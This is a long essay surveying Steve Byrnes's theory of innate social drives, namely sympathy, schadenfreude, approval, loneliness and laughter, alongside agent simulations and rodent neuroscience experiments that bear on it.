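Your boss's pain is three times as unpleasant to you as your neighbor's, although you like them equally and they are suffering equally. Your enemy's pain is pleasant. Just hearing that your enemy was injured would be rewarding, which is schadenfreude. That reward could also train you to injure your enemy yourself, which is spite.

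A simple product is probably wrong when arousal is very high. Byrnes suspects that arousal amplifies all good and bad things, social or not, and that enough arousal is itself unpleasant, as when people feel overwhelmed. So a gruesome injury might upset you even if the victim were your enemy.

A commenter on *Social drives 1* raised a more general version of this problem. People sometimes feel real compassion for a wounded enemy soldier while still wanting his side to lose. Byrnes answered that the parameter depends on which aspect of a person you attend to, and can flip within a second or two. He thinks it flips midway through a sentence that first deplores Genghis Khan's killings and then admires his leadership. People can also partly choose how to see someone, and some take pride in being merciful.

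This may well be right, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Nobody can yet measure the parameter, so if it can flip that quickly, the theory can explain both pity for an enemy and delight at his injury. The commenter said that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went. Byrnes replied that he knew the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and that much of his answer had been early, low-confidence brainstorming.

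### Four kinds of reward from one circuit

Byrnes sorts the situations that trigger the circuit by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: you want them to like you and think well of you |
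| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

"Friend" here includes people you admire from a distance. Each name covers a loose group of situations, and the circuit does the same calculation in all of them, with no separate input for whether the other person is thinking about you. What you learn to want depends on what is happening when you get the reward, so someone whose circuit fires mostly during eye contact will learn different desires from someone whose circuit fires mostly when they see strangers.

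Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could account for so much, but he admits there was no reason to expect it, since evolution could just as well have produced two or seven. He also thinks that play, loneliness, love and lust have their own circuits.

### How sympathy fails

Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering. Byrnes thinks it also underlies much of moral reasoning. When people consider a principle such as preventing the suffering of every sentient being, they notice that the idea appeals to them, and Sympathy Reward is a large part of the reason.

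After helping, people often feel better than they did before they noticed the problem. Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward, because sympathy alone would only relieve the helper's distress. His circuit may be able to produce this pleasure without Approval Reward, since a friend who is delighted to be out of trouble has a positive P.

But if a friend's suffering is unpleasant for you, you also have a motive to stop it from registering. Byrnes lists several ways to do this, and each one changes a term in the formula:

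- You can look away and think about something else, or attend to the person without registering them as a person, for instance by focusing on a deformity and not the face. Then C is 0.
- You can come to feel that the person is unimportant, which lowers A.
- You can find some reason to see them as an enemy, which makes F negative.
- You can persuade yourself that they are doing fine, which changes P.

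He thinks people do all of these, mostly without noticing, through the same motivated reasoning that keeps them from opening a worrying letter. A slave owner who decides that his slaves are content, or that they aren't quite people, spares himself a punishment he would otherwise feel. On this account, dehumanizing others can result from sympathy, because someone with no sympathy would feel no discomfort to escape.

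People can easily look away from someone else's suffering, so Byrnes finds it more puzzling that they ever keep looking. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine oneself as an obviously compassionate person. Anxiety can also pull attention back to a friend's trouble, and love or a wish for company may keep people at a sick person's bedside.

The same commenter pointed out that sympathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. A reader may feel more for one trapped child than for the thousands who died in the same earthquake. Byrnes replied that a news report is several steps removed from the faces and voices that drive the circuit directly. That would explain why the report moves people so little, but not why one victim in a report moves them more than thousands do. The commenter's suggestion, that attention can take in only one vivid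 person at a time, seems to explain this better.

The opposite error is pity for something that can't suffer. Byrnes's silly example is a teddy bear, and his serious one is Blake Lemoine, the engineer who tried to help Google's language model LaMDA. Byrnes takes no position on whether insects feel anything, but he describes how a person could become convinced that they do. A gnawing worry holds the person's attention, and their mind builds a story that would justify it, whether or not the story is true.

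Pity can also go wrong when the suffering is real. People tend to want for others whatever they would like themselves. They may also want to end someone's unhappiness against that person's will, and Byrnes thinks this partly explains the history of lobotomies. Sympathetic people are easy to manipulate with a display of distress, and may help the person in front of them at the expense of everyone else. Byrnes thinks this last failing is what Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy* (2016) gets right. He disagrees with Bloom's claim that rational compassion has nothing to do with empathy, because he thinks people would have little reason to be rationally compassionate without Sympathy Reward.

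People learn from childhood that someone who is upset by their troubles is good to have around, so they watch for sympathy in others. Suppose Alice spends an afternoon with Bob, who is suffering, and then leaves in a relaxed mood. She looks callous, though she did him no more harm than people who never met him. Byrnes thinks this explains why people so often blame those who get involved in a problem and don't solve it. It would also explain why Alice escapes blame if she gives everything she has, fails, and weeps about it.

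### Would empathy arise without a special circuit?

Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, thinks that evolution didn't have to build a special mechanism for empathy. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes at length from his 2023 essay. A brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model, which estimates how good a new situation is from its similarity to familiar ones. Your brain's pattern for "I'm getting a hug" overlaps with its pattern for "she's getting a hug", because a hug is much the same whoever receives it. A reward model that generalizes smoothly will therefore assign some value to her hug, even if every underlying reward is selfish. In Millidge's view, evolution then adjusted this default empathy, and often reduced it, for example towards rivals.

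Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the patterns do overlap, but that the overlap doesn't make anyone care about others for long. Tofu and feta look alike, yet nobody likes feta because they like tofu. Eating them gives different results, so the brain learns to value them separately. "I'm eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" also have very different results, since only the first fills your stomach. A baby who loves hugs might briefly enjoy seeing another baby get one, but no pleasant touch follows, so the learning algorithm corrects its mistake. Byrnes doubts that the effect would last five minutes.

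He allows that correction can be slow when a mistake does little harm. If you tense your stomach when you see someone else take a punch, you lose almost nothing, and being ready for one real blow is worth fifty needless flinches. But people have submitted to torture and drastically changed their lives out of empathy, and he thinks such weak leftover reactions can't explain that.

A commenter suggested that the environment might sustain empathy without a special circuit. A small child depends on other people, so their happiness predicts food and comfort for the child, and the learning algorithm has no error to correct. Byrnes answered that such kindness should end when it stops benefiting the person who shows it. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't keep avoiding it once he was old enough. He added that teenagers are notorious for ignoring their parents' feelings even while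 they still depend on them.

Byrnes seems to be right about ordinary learning algorithms, but his own theory also has to protect a similar overlap from correction. In it, the predictor that reads out Zoe's stress stops learning while your attention is away from your own body. Byrnes recalls that when he raised the objection with Millidge, Millidge answered that some mechanism might protect the overlap, which Byrnes found a bit vague. If he recalls correctly, they disagree mainly about how specific that mechanism has to be.

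Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* describes experiments in which the USC psychologist Yi Zhang and her colleagues tried to create empathy from ordinary rewards. Participants watched a cartoon character go through small highs and lows, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show the participant's gain or loss. Those who regularly gained from the character's happy moments later reported more empathy in new scenes where they gained nothing. They were also more likely to choose a gift card the character would like, even when they lost points by doing so, or at least to hesitate before choosing another.

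This result can be explained without an innate response to a happy sound. The simplest explanation is conditioning, with the character's happiness becoming attractive because gains had followed it. Byrnes's circuit offers another explanation. The gains might have shifted the character towards "friend", and Sympathy Reward would then make the character's happiness rewarding. Conditioned liking should fade once the gains stop for good, whereas Sympathy Reward would keep renewing it. Wachtel reports that the effect outlasted the rewards, but testing between the two explanations would require following people for much longer than a few new scenes.

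### Agents with coupled needs

Simulations can show what happens when an agent knows about another's need but has no reason to care. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) built agents that learn by trial and error to keep their own energy near a set level. An agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from that level, and the agent gets a reward whenever D falls. In the simplest world, one agent has food and chooses at every step between eating it and passing it to a partner who can't get any. An agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low at each step, and the trial ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

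Agents that regulated only themselves rarely passed the food, and being able to see the partner's energy made no difference. They learned to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to their own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

An agent that had this coupling but could not see its partner passed food constantly, whether or not the partner needed it. An agent that had the coupling and could see its partner passed food more often when the partner was low.

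In this world, the uncoupled agents' failure follows from the rules, because eating is always the best move for an agent that looks after only itself. Their failure is more interesting in a larger world where both agents move around and either may have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. A selfish agent might gain from keeping its partner alive there, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

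Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made the agents infer their partner's state. A fixed rule, the same for both agents, turned each one's energy into a visible "expression" of five numbers. Each agent learned to translate its own expressions back into energy, then applied that translation to its partner's expressions. Byrnes's predictor for bodily feelings is supposed to do much the same when it learns from your body and then responds to Zoe's.

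Yoshida and Man tested this in a corridor where the agent had to carry food to its partner. The pair survived for about 350 steps without coupling and about 2,100 with it. Coupled agents that could also observe the partner's expression or inferred state lasted between 2,600 and 2,800 steps. The researchers were surprised that coupled agents that had never learned the translation still survived for 1,100 to 1,600 steps, though results varied very widely between runs.

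These agents don't settle the dispute with Millidge, because their rewards came from a fixed formula rather than a learned reward model that could spill over. Yoshida and Man also chose the 0.5 by hand. It fills the role that arousal and the friend–enemy parameter share in Byrnes's circuit, so the simulations show that caring about a partner can produce helping, but they don't explain where the caring comes from. The coupled agents also have an advantage over people because they can't look away from their partner.

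### Rats that free other rats

Real animals help each other in some laboratory experiments. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut inside a restrainer that opened only from the outside. The hour-long sessions ran daily for 12 days. If the free rat hadn't opened the door within 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway. The free rats were always males of one white strain, and the trapped rats were from either that strain or a black-and-white one.

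| Trapped rat | Free rat's background | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| White cagemate | Ordinary | 6 of 8 |
| White stranger | Ordinary | 10 of 12 |
| Black-and-white stranger | Had never met that strain | 4 of 16 |
| Black-and-white cagemate | Had lived with this rat for two weeks | 5 of 7 |
| Black-and-white stranger | Had once lived with another rat of that strain | 8 of 12 |
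| Black-and-white stranger | Grew up with that strain from birth | 5 of 8 |
| White stranger | Grew up with the other strain from birth | 1 of 8 |

Across the groups, 34 of 47 rats freed a rat of a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 freed one of an unfamiliar strain. The white rats that grew up among black-and-white ones treated other white rats as outsiders, except for one, the only one that had been with other white pups after its eyes opened.

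This fits a friend–enemy parameter that a predictor learns from experience and extends from one individual to others like it. Rats also fought less with rats they had learned to free. The tendency to exclude outsiders may develop with age. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, describes a study in which adolescent rats freed outsiders too, but adults didn't.

Byrnes says that rat helping doesn't require his circuit. Perhaps rats make a certain squeak when they are happy, and hearing it is innately rewarding. For a trapped rat, the corresponding cue would be an alarm call that other rats innately dislike. But Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found no difference in the number of alarm calls between familiar and unfamiliar strains, so the call would have to matter only when it came from a familiar strain. Such an explanation doesn't need a readout of feelings, but it still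 needs something like the friend–enemy parameter.

A wish for company is harder to rule out. In these sessions the freed rat stayed in the arena, and a rat might prefer the company of a kind it knows. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats that had been trained to open the door opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty restrainer. They could have done so because the cagemate's distress upset them or because they wanted company. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats on the anti-anxiety drug midazolam stopped freeing cagemates but still opened a restrainer to get chocolate, so the drug hadn't just made them sluggish. It may have made them less upset by the other rat's distress, but it might also have reduced their interest in company.

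Rats were more active around a trapped cagemate than around a trapped stranger of a familiar strain, but freed both about equally. This is a slight problem for Byrnes because, if activity is a fair measure of arousal, the more aroused rats should have helped more. But whether a rat opens a door is a crude measure of how much it wants to, so the test could easily have missed a difference in motivation.

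Byrnes also cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats in a T-shaped maze would choose the arm that helped another rat. Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015) used a similar design in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*. A rat got the same food whichever way it went, but one choice also delivered food to a neighboring compartment, which held either another rat or a toy. Rats chose the option that fed both compartments more often when the neighbor was a rat.

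A happy squeak from the other rat would explain this result very well. The toy shows that the rats didn't just prefer one side of the maze, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because toys don't squeak. *Exploring rodent prosociality* points out that a rat that chooses food for both also gets to eat in company, with only a perforated wall between them. An earlier study reported that a rat would free another even when this gave the freed rat access to the first rat's food. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, tested this more systematically by giving rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat, and did not find altruistic sharing.

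All of these experiments concern compassion. Rats do threaten and attack each other, but Byrnes found no evidence either way on whether a rat will go out of its way to make a rat it hates suffer. So far, then, no evidence from rats supports the spite half of his circuit.

### Mice that seem to rescue each other

In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), mice left with an unconscious cagemate sniffed, groomed and licked it. Most of all, they gripped its tongue with their teeth and pulled repeatedly. Nine mice that woke up alone took longer to get back on their feet than ten that had a companion. Pinching the tongue also sped up waking, but pinching a paw or the back did not. The bystanders behaved this way only toward living animals. Males treated strangers and cagemates alike, but females pulled the tongues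 of strangers less.

An unconscious mouse doesn't squeak, so a happy sound can't start the behavior. But it doesn't show any feelings either, so Byrnes's readout has little to detect. The onlooker may simply be investigating a limp, unresponsive mouse. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* makes this argument about a related experiment, in which an unconscious mouse activated oxytocin neurons in the onlooker. Those neurons can make a mouse approach and investigate, which may well lead it to the mouth and eyes of a mouse lying on its back. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool*, a 2019 study of mice that freed cagemates from tubes, similarly attributes the behavior to interest in the tube.

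The philosopher Patricia Churchland traced concern for others to attachment, the bond that keeps parents caring for their young. Newer work on mice gives her approach some support. According to UCLA Health, comforting another adult and caring for pups both released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and both depended on a brain area scientists once regarded mainly as a parenting center. The researchers think evolution reused the machinery of parental care for helping adults.

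If they are right, helping might have begun as a response to helpless young that later extended to adults in distress, and it wouldn't have required a general readout of feelings. The finding is also compatible with Byrnes's circuit. The area involved is the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, roughly where he guessed the conspecific flag might be.

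## Loneliness and play

The medial preoptic area also contains one of the best candidates yet found in a mammal for an innate social drive. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of neurons there that seem to make mice want company and then stop wanting it.

Researchers separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage, kept each one alone for up to five days, and then put two of them together for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting. The effect stopped growing after five days, and it wore off after an hour together. Isolated mice didn't become more anxious or more interested in objects, so they seemed to want company specifically. The effect appeared in all six strains tested but was much stronger in some, which suggests that genes influence how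 much a mouse minds being alone.

The researchers then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus. One group, the "isolation" neurons, fired while a mouse was alone and stopped promptly when her sister came back. Another group did the reverse. The isolation neurons also fired more strongly in mice that went on to seek more contact. To find out whether these neurons caused the behavior, Liu and colleagues made them sensitive to light and used light to turn them on or off, in tests with 6 to 11 mice each.

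| Neurons | Effect of turning them on | Effect of turning them off |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons | Mice that already had company sought more of it, and avoided the place where this happened | Isolated mice sought less company |
| Reunion neurons | Isolated mice sought less company, and mice preferred the place where this happened | No increase in the contact that isolated mice sought |

Stimulating the isolation neurons before a reunion made mice seek more contact afterwards, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. So the neurons seem to build up a need for contact rather than just pushing a mouse towards whoever is nearby. The null result for the reunion neurons is a weakness. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method missed some of these neurons, or that mice have other ways of becoming satisfied.

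The arrangement closely resembles the one for hunger, where one group of hypothalamic neurons promotes eating and another promotes fullness. Most of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so being with others can shut off the need for company. Like the hunger neurons, the isolation neurons have several effects through separate connections. Stimulating their connection to the habenula, a region that handles unpleasant events, made mice avoid a place without changing how much they ate or socialized. Stimulating their connection to a hypothalamic area that controls appetite made mice eat less but was not unpleasant.

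The effect on appetite may not be general. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that isolated mice ate more, and that activity in the insular cortex during isolation affected how much they preferred company later. Byrnes's account can include a role for the cortex, but the two groups in the hypothalamus are then probably not the whole mechanism.

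### How a mouse knows it is alone

To find out what the mice had missed, Liu and colleagues separated sisters with a perforated divider that let sounds and smells through. After three days, the sisters sought about as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Blind and sighted mice of the same strain behaved alike, and mice that couldn't detect pheromones with the usual organ still reacted normally to isolation and reunion. Touch did matter, because a drug that dulled it made mice take longer to satisfy their need for company, and mice without certain touch neurons sought less contact after isolation.

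The researchers then gave isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth. The idea came from Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys clung to a cloth "mother" rather than a wire one. Mice that ran through the tunnel 30 times sought less company afterwards, while a bare tunnel did not have this effect. Soft touch inhibited more than 90 percent of the 15 isolation neurons they recorded in this test and excited about 35 percent of the 27 reunion neurons.

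These findings are encouraging for Byrnes's theory because the neurons are in the hypothalamus, change what a mouse wants, and produce both pleasant and unpleasant states. But they are also a bit disappointing, because the drive doesn't require the brain to solve the symbol grounding problem. Touch, like taste, reaches the brain by fixed routes, so the drive can work without the mouse's concept of a sister.

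Factors other than touch may also matter. In recordings from four mice, the two groups of neurons reacted differently to a strange female than to a returning sister, perhaps because the mice recognized their sisters or because strangers touched them less. Mice of a less sociable strain also showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. Byrnes warned in the original version of *A Theory of Laughter* that the importance of touch here doesn't carry over to other social instincts. Mating in rodents, for example, depends partly on pheromones.

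### Seeking company without enjoying it

A mouse might approach another because company is pleasant or because being alone is unpleasant. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016) found a way to tell these apart by studying a little-known group of dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, part of the brainstem. The connections that excite these neurons were stronger after a mouse had spent 24 hours alone, but not after a group of mice had been moved to a new cage together. The neurons also responded more strongly to the first contact with another mouse in mice that had been isolated.

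When Matthews and colleagues activated these neurons with light, mice spent more time near another mouse. Mice that were alone avoided places where the light came on and wouldn't work to turn it on. They should have done the opposite if the neurons signaled that company was pleasant. Turning the neurons off reduced isolated mice's interest in company but made no difference to mice that had been living in a group. The researchers concluded that the neurons produce a "loneliness-like" state.

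Even this state may have separable parts. According to the review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, the neurons' connections to one part of the amygdala promote social behavior, and their connections to another part regulate the unpleasant feeling. In the two mouse studies, the hypothalamic neurons fire throughout isolation, while the dorsal raphe neurons respond when it ends. Liu and colleagues found that their reunion neurons connect to the dorsal raphe, so the two groups may belong to one larger circuit. Nobody has shown how they work together.

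### Ten hours alone

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova (2020) and her colleagues looked for something similar in people. Forty healthy adults with plenty of friends each spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., with no email, social media or fiction. On another day, they fasted for ten hours. After each day, they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favorite foods, their favorite social activities, and flowers.

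Thirty-six of the 40 participants felt lonelier after their day alone. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their craving for company at 66 on average, compared with 80 for food after fasting. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, which reports a separate experiment, also found that going without food affected hunger almost twice as strongly as isolation affected loneliness.

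The brain scans give weaker support for the comparison with hunger than the paper's title suggests. Tomova and her colleagues examined two neighboring midbrain areas that are rich in dopamine neurons. Across these areas as a whole, social pictures produced no greater response after isolation than after fasting. A difference appeared only in the parts of the midbrain that had responded most to reward and novelty in a separate task. Even there, the response to social pictures after isolation was not significantly higher than on an ordinary day. The clearer change from an ordinary day was a weaker response to food after isolation.

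They also trained a computer program to tell food from flowers using the midbrain activity of hungry participants, then tested it on social pictures. It was right 54 percent of the time after isolation and 53 percent on an ordinary day, when chance was 50 percent. People whose midbrain responded more to social pictures reported more craving on a questionnaire before the scan, but not when they rated it during the scan. People who were lonelier in their daily lives responded less to a day of isolation, both in their brain activity and in how much company they craved while looking at the pictures. We would expect them to respond more if the need for company simply built up with time alone.

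The mouse circuit responds to touch, which doesn't explain why email and novels might serve as a kind of company for people. Tomova's team banned both during the day alone for that reason. Byrnes's short-term predictors partly explain how this could work, since a child who hears a parent's voice while being held could learn to respond to the voice, and later to a letter. But predicting food doesn't end hunger, and thinking about lunch usually makes it worse. If touch also satisfies the human drive, it's unclear why a phone call from a friend can make you less lonely rather than more. People can also feel lonely in a crowd that is touching them on all sides. The human drive may instead respond directly to voices and faces, perhaps through something like the conspecific flag. Liu and colleagues' experiments can't show which explanation is right.

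### A rule for laughter

Byrnes considers play a simpler case because he thinks it doesn't require any readout of what another person feels. In *A Theory of Laughter*, published in 2023 and revised in 2024, he adopts the old idea that laughter is a play signal. Young animals fight and chase each other as practice for serious situations, and a play-fight can easily turn into a real one. A dog's play bow shows that it isn't attacking in earnest. Rats chirp at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, and Byrnes thinks these chirps and human laughter have the same origin.

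He proposed that a group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem follows a rule, which a commenter quoted in its original form. In outline, it goes like this:

- **IF** there is some evidence of danger,
- **AND** there is stronger evidence of safety at the same time,
- **AND** there is evidence of a social setting,
- **THEN** produce play signals, such as laughter, and feel somewhat more energetic and less worried.

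"Evidence" here means innate signals, not conscious beliefs. The danger signals would be some of those that raise your heart rate, and the safety signals would be some of those that calm your body. Byrnes later replaced "danger" and "safety" with "high stakes" and "low stakes", because asking someone on a date can make your heart pound without putting you in danger.

Byrnes also dropped the social condition. An autistic reader had told him that it didn't match their experience, and he had come to suspect that autistic people often lack the innate signals of a social setting. His rule therefore implied that they should never laugh, which is obviously false. He had originally added the condition because the psychologist Robert Provine found that people laugh 30 times less often when they are alone. Byrnes now thinks that people mostly feel a mild chuckle and make it louder for others. That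 may be true, but he had earlier found the factor of 30 too large to explain in such ways, and he changed his mind because of the problem with autism, not because of new evidence about laughter.

### Tickling and a joke

Tickling fits the rule well. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable place, such as the front of your neck, startles you and raises your arousal. If a trusted friend is doing it, you also feel safe, so you laugh. You would probably scream if someone who frightened you did the same thing. You can't tickle yourself because your own touch doesn't startle you, just as the sound of your own voice doesn't. People who enjoy being tickled still push the hand away from their most ticklish spots, because touch there raises their arousal enough to overwhelm the feeling of safety.

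A joke has to produce both signals with words. Byrnes's example came first in a survey of the world's funniest jokes. A hunter collapses in the woods, and his friend calls the emergency services to say that he is dead. The operator tells the friend to first make sure the hunter is dead. The operator hears a shot, and then the friend comes back on the line and asks what to do next.

1. You first think of the call as an emergency, where making sure means checking for a pulse. The emergency raises your arousal.
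2. The shot makes you think of hunting, where making sure means finishing off an animal. Byrnes thinks that this way of seeing the situation produces the signal of safety.
3. Your thoughts can switch between the two several times a second, but arousal takes perhaps a second or two to fade. Both signals are therefore present at once, and you laugh.

The second step is the least convincing because the friend gets shot in the hunting version. Byrnes doesn't find the joke very funny. But the laughter circuit would need only two signals, and predictors could learn to trigger them in response to almost any thought.

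The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* lists superiority, relief and incongruity as the three traditional explanations of humor. Byrnes thinks each describes one way the two signals can occur together. His theory also covers laughter unrelated to jokes. Provine's assistants judged that only 10 to 20 percent of the remarks people laughed at in public were even remotely humorous. The others included remarks like "Can I join you?"

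One commenter objected that stepping in front of a car that stops just in time involves surprise, arousal and relief, but isn't funny. Byrnes replied that you would still be on edge minutes later, so the safety signal would arrive too late to overlap with the danger. Another commenter thought that humor mainly comes from bringing two ways of seeing something into conflict. Byrnes accepted that this happens in many jokes, but argued that it isn't enough to make something funny. For example, if someone telling you the story of Goldilocks stops to mention that it takes four minutes, you switch from one way of seeing things to another without laughing.

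These are good answers, but they show how flexible the theory is. Byrnes counts confusion, embarrassment, disgust, surprise and broken taboos as possible sources of arousal, so it is hard to think of a joke without one. He expects readers to accuse him of special pleading and calls the complaint fair. A proper test of the rule would require finding the neurons and measuring the two signals before an animal laughs.

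### Looking for play in the rat's brain

In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) recorded from the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps control instinctive behavior, while they tickled rats and let them chase a hand in a game (described in Science News). Neurons in the region's side columns became much more active during both tickling and chasing, and less active in conditions that made the rats anxious. When the researchers temporarily shut these columns down, the rats were less ticklish and played less.

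The effect of anxiety fits Byrnes's condition that safety must outweigh danger. But an area can be necessary for play without controlling when play happens, and Byrnes thinks that control lies elsewhere, probably in the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by tracing connections back from the play columns. One candidate is the parvafox nucleus, a small cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus, because destroying it cut rodents' laughter by more than 90%. However, stimulating it seems to produce defensive behavior, so it may supply only the danger signal, or laughter may have dropped because the damage spread to neighboring areas. Another candidate is the medial preoptic area, where stimulation can make rats chirp.

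The cortex doesn't seem to be essential for play. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats played much as usual after their cortex was removed, although he couldn't find measurements of whether they still chirped. *When laughter arrests speech* reports that tickling people activates the hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray, but many other things activate those regions, and tickling activates plenty of cortex too. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* notes that most such studies were designed to explain laughter, and that scientists still know very little about how the human brain produces ticklishness.

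### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp spent decades on a similar search. *Crying With Laughter* recounts how he watched adolescent rats play and noticed that one often pinned the other on its back for two or three seconds. He used these pins to measure play, and about twenty years later he began tickling rats. Vigorous tickling with repeated pinning produced the most chirps of the methods he and Jeffrey Burgdorf tried.

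Panksepp believed that all mammals inherit seven basic emotional systems in the older parts of the brain. He named them SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (which he later also called GRIEF) and PLAY. PANIC makes a young animal cry when it loses its mother, so it is the closest of the seven to loneliness. Much of his evidence came from electrically stimulating the brain. A current in the right place could set off a whole pattern of emotional behavior, and animals would work to get some of these currents and to escape others. He concluded that the systems produce feelings as well as behavior.

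The main criticism, argued most strongly by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, is that a circuit for a behavior is not the same as a circuit for an emotion. A frightened rat may freeze, run or attack, and different circuits control each response. Barrett doubts that any single circuit corresponds to "fear" and argues that people construct emotions from bodily feelings, using concepts they have learned.

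The newer work on mice gives her some support. Liu and colleagues could make isolation unpleasant through one connection and reduce appetite through another, so even a mouse's loneliness seems to have separable parts. The criticism applies less to Byrnes's version than to Panksepp's, because Byrnes doesn't expect innate signals to match everyday words for emotions, or people to be aware of all of them. But this also makes it harder to draw conclusions about people from mice. If the innate signal is only roughly what people call loneliness, learned concepts may account for much of the rest, including the difference between missing company and missing one particular person.

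## Wanting to be liked, admired or feared

Most people want others to think well of them, and they care much more about some people's opinions than others'. Byrnes attributes this wish to Approval Reward, which rewards you when a friend or someone you admire seems to feel good about you and punishes you when they seem to feel bad about you. In *Social drives 1*, he adds that it makes people want to get credit for helping others and avoid blame for harming them.

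Psychologists disagree about where the wish to be liked, admired or feared comes from. Abraham Maslow wrote in 1943 of an innate desire for reputation or prestige, but people could also learn to want these things because they are useful. Byrnes's *Social status part 2/2* (2024) gives examples of how innate and learned motives can lead to the same behavior. People keep away from cliff edges partly because they know a fall would hurt and partly because of an innate fear of heights. They avoid playing with a loaded gun only because they have learned that it is dangerous, and they avoid a large, harmless spider only because of an innate fear.

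### Could people learn to want admiration?

Byrnes believes that people in every culture want others to like and admire them, but he doesn't treat this as proof of an innate drive. Children everywhere have similar learning algorithms and, in some ways, similar lives, so they could all learn the same habit, which he calls convergent learning. In *Valence and social status* (2023), his first attempt to explain this wish, he complains that evolutionary psychologists tend to ignore convergent learning, and says they were lucky to be right about status.

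He favors an innate drive as the explanation for much the same reasons as in Rita's case: the wish appears early, varies from person to person, and persists even when nothing else depends on it. A reader of the essay thought learning could explain all of this.

A baby depends on adults, so it has good reason to learn quickly how to please them. Wanting admiration early in life therefore seems to be weak evidence that the desire is innate, unless it appears before children could have learned what admiration brings.

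The reader also objected that Byrnes couldn't use both the universality of the wish and its variability as evidence for genes. Byrnes answered that everyone might have the same circuit with a different setting. If a thought contains X units of evidence that others think well of you, it feels good in proportion to F × X, and F differs between people. Hunger seems to work this way too. His own children hardly seem to want food when they are hungry and just get crankier. This makes the two observations consistent, but people who grew up among different parents and friends could also learn to care about approval to different degrees. The reader, who reported no feelings about status, might have a very low F or have learned that status didn't matter much.

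The best evidence that the desire for admiration is innate would be that people want admiration beyond its practical benefits. Byrnes writes that he would be far more excited to learn that Taylor Swift thought fondly of him than that some random teenager did. One reader replied that attention from Swift could bring many advantages. A better comparison is between praise from Tom Hanks, whom you will never meet again, and praise from an official who is about to decide on your building permit. If Hanks's praise would please you more, you can't just be calculating what each of them could do for you.

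But learned desires don't require a calculation. Someone who has often gained from the approval of admired people might come to enjoy it from anyone they admire, including Hanks. Byrnes would reply, as he did about tofu and feta, that a learning algorithm eventually corrects a liking that no reward follows. In 2025 he added a more general rule to *Valence & Liking / Admiring* (2024), the essay that replaced his first attempt. He thinks people want something either because a reward signal has regularly followed it within about a second, and still does, or because they are consciously using it to get something else, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. The practical benefits of a good reputation usually take much longer than a second to arrive, and people who enjoy a compliment are rarely thinking about those benefits. Byrnes concludes that feeling admired must itself trigger a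 reward signal.

This is his best argument, but it depends on his view of how the brain assigns credit for rewards, and it doesn't rule out a simpler innate drive. Praise usually comes with a smile or a warm voice, and for a child it may come with a hug. If these are innately rewarding, a child could learn to want praise without an innate response to admiration itself.

Byrnes describes how his son begs him to listen to his latest discovery in the video game Zelda. Even if Byrnes says immediately afterwards that he isn't impressed, the boy is still delighted and comes back the next day. The boy gets no obvious practical benefit from this, although his father's attention may be enough. Byrnes thinks the boy finds his discovery so exciting that he can't really imagine his father finding it dull.

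Byrnes argues that even if people can work out for themselves that a good reputation is useful, they may still need an innate drive to seek one, because knowing something is useful often isn't enough to make people do it. People who can't feel pain are often careless with their bodies, even though they know their injuries will cause trouble later. Similarly, a child who knew that friends are useful but had no innate drive to be liked might be just as careless with friends.

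### A circuit of its own

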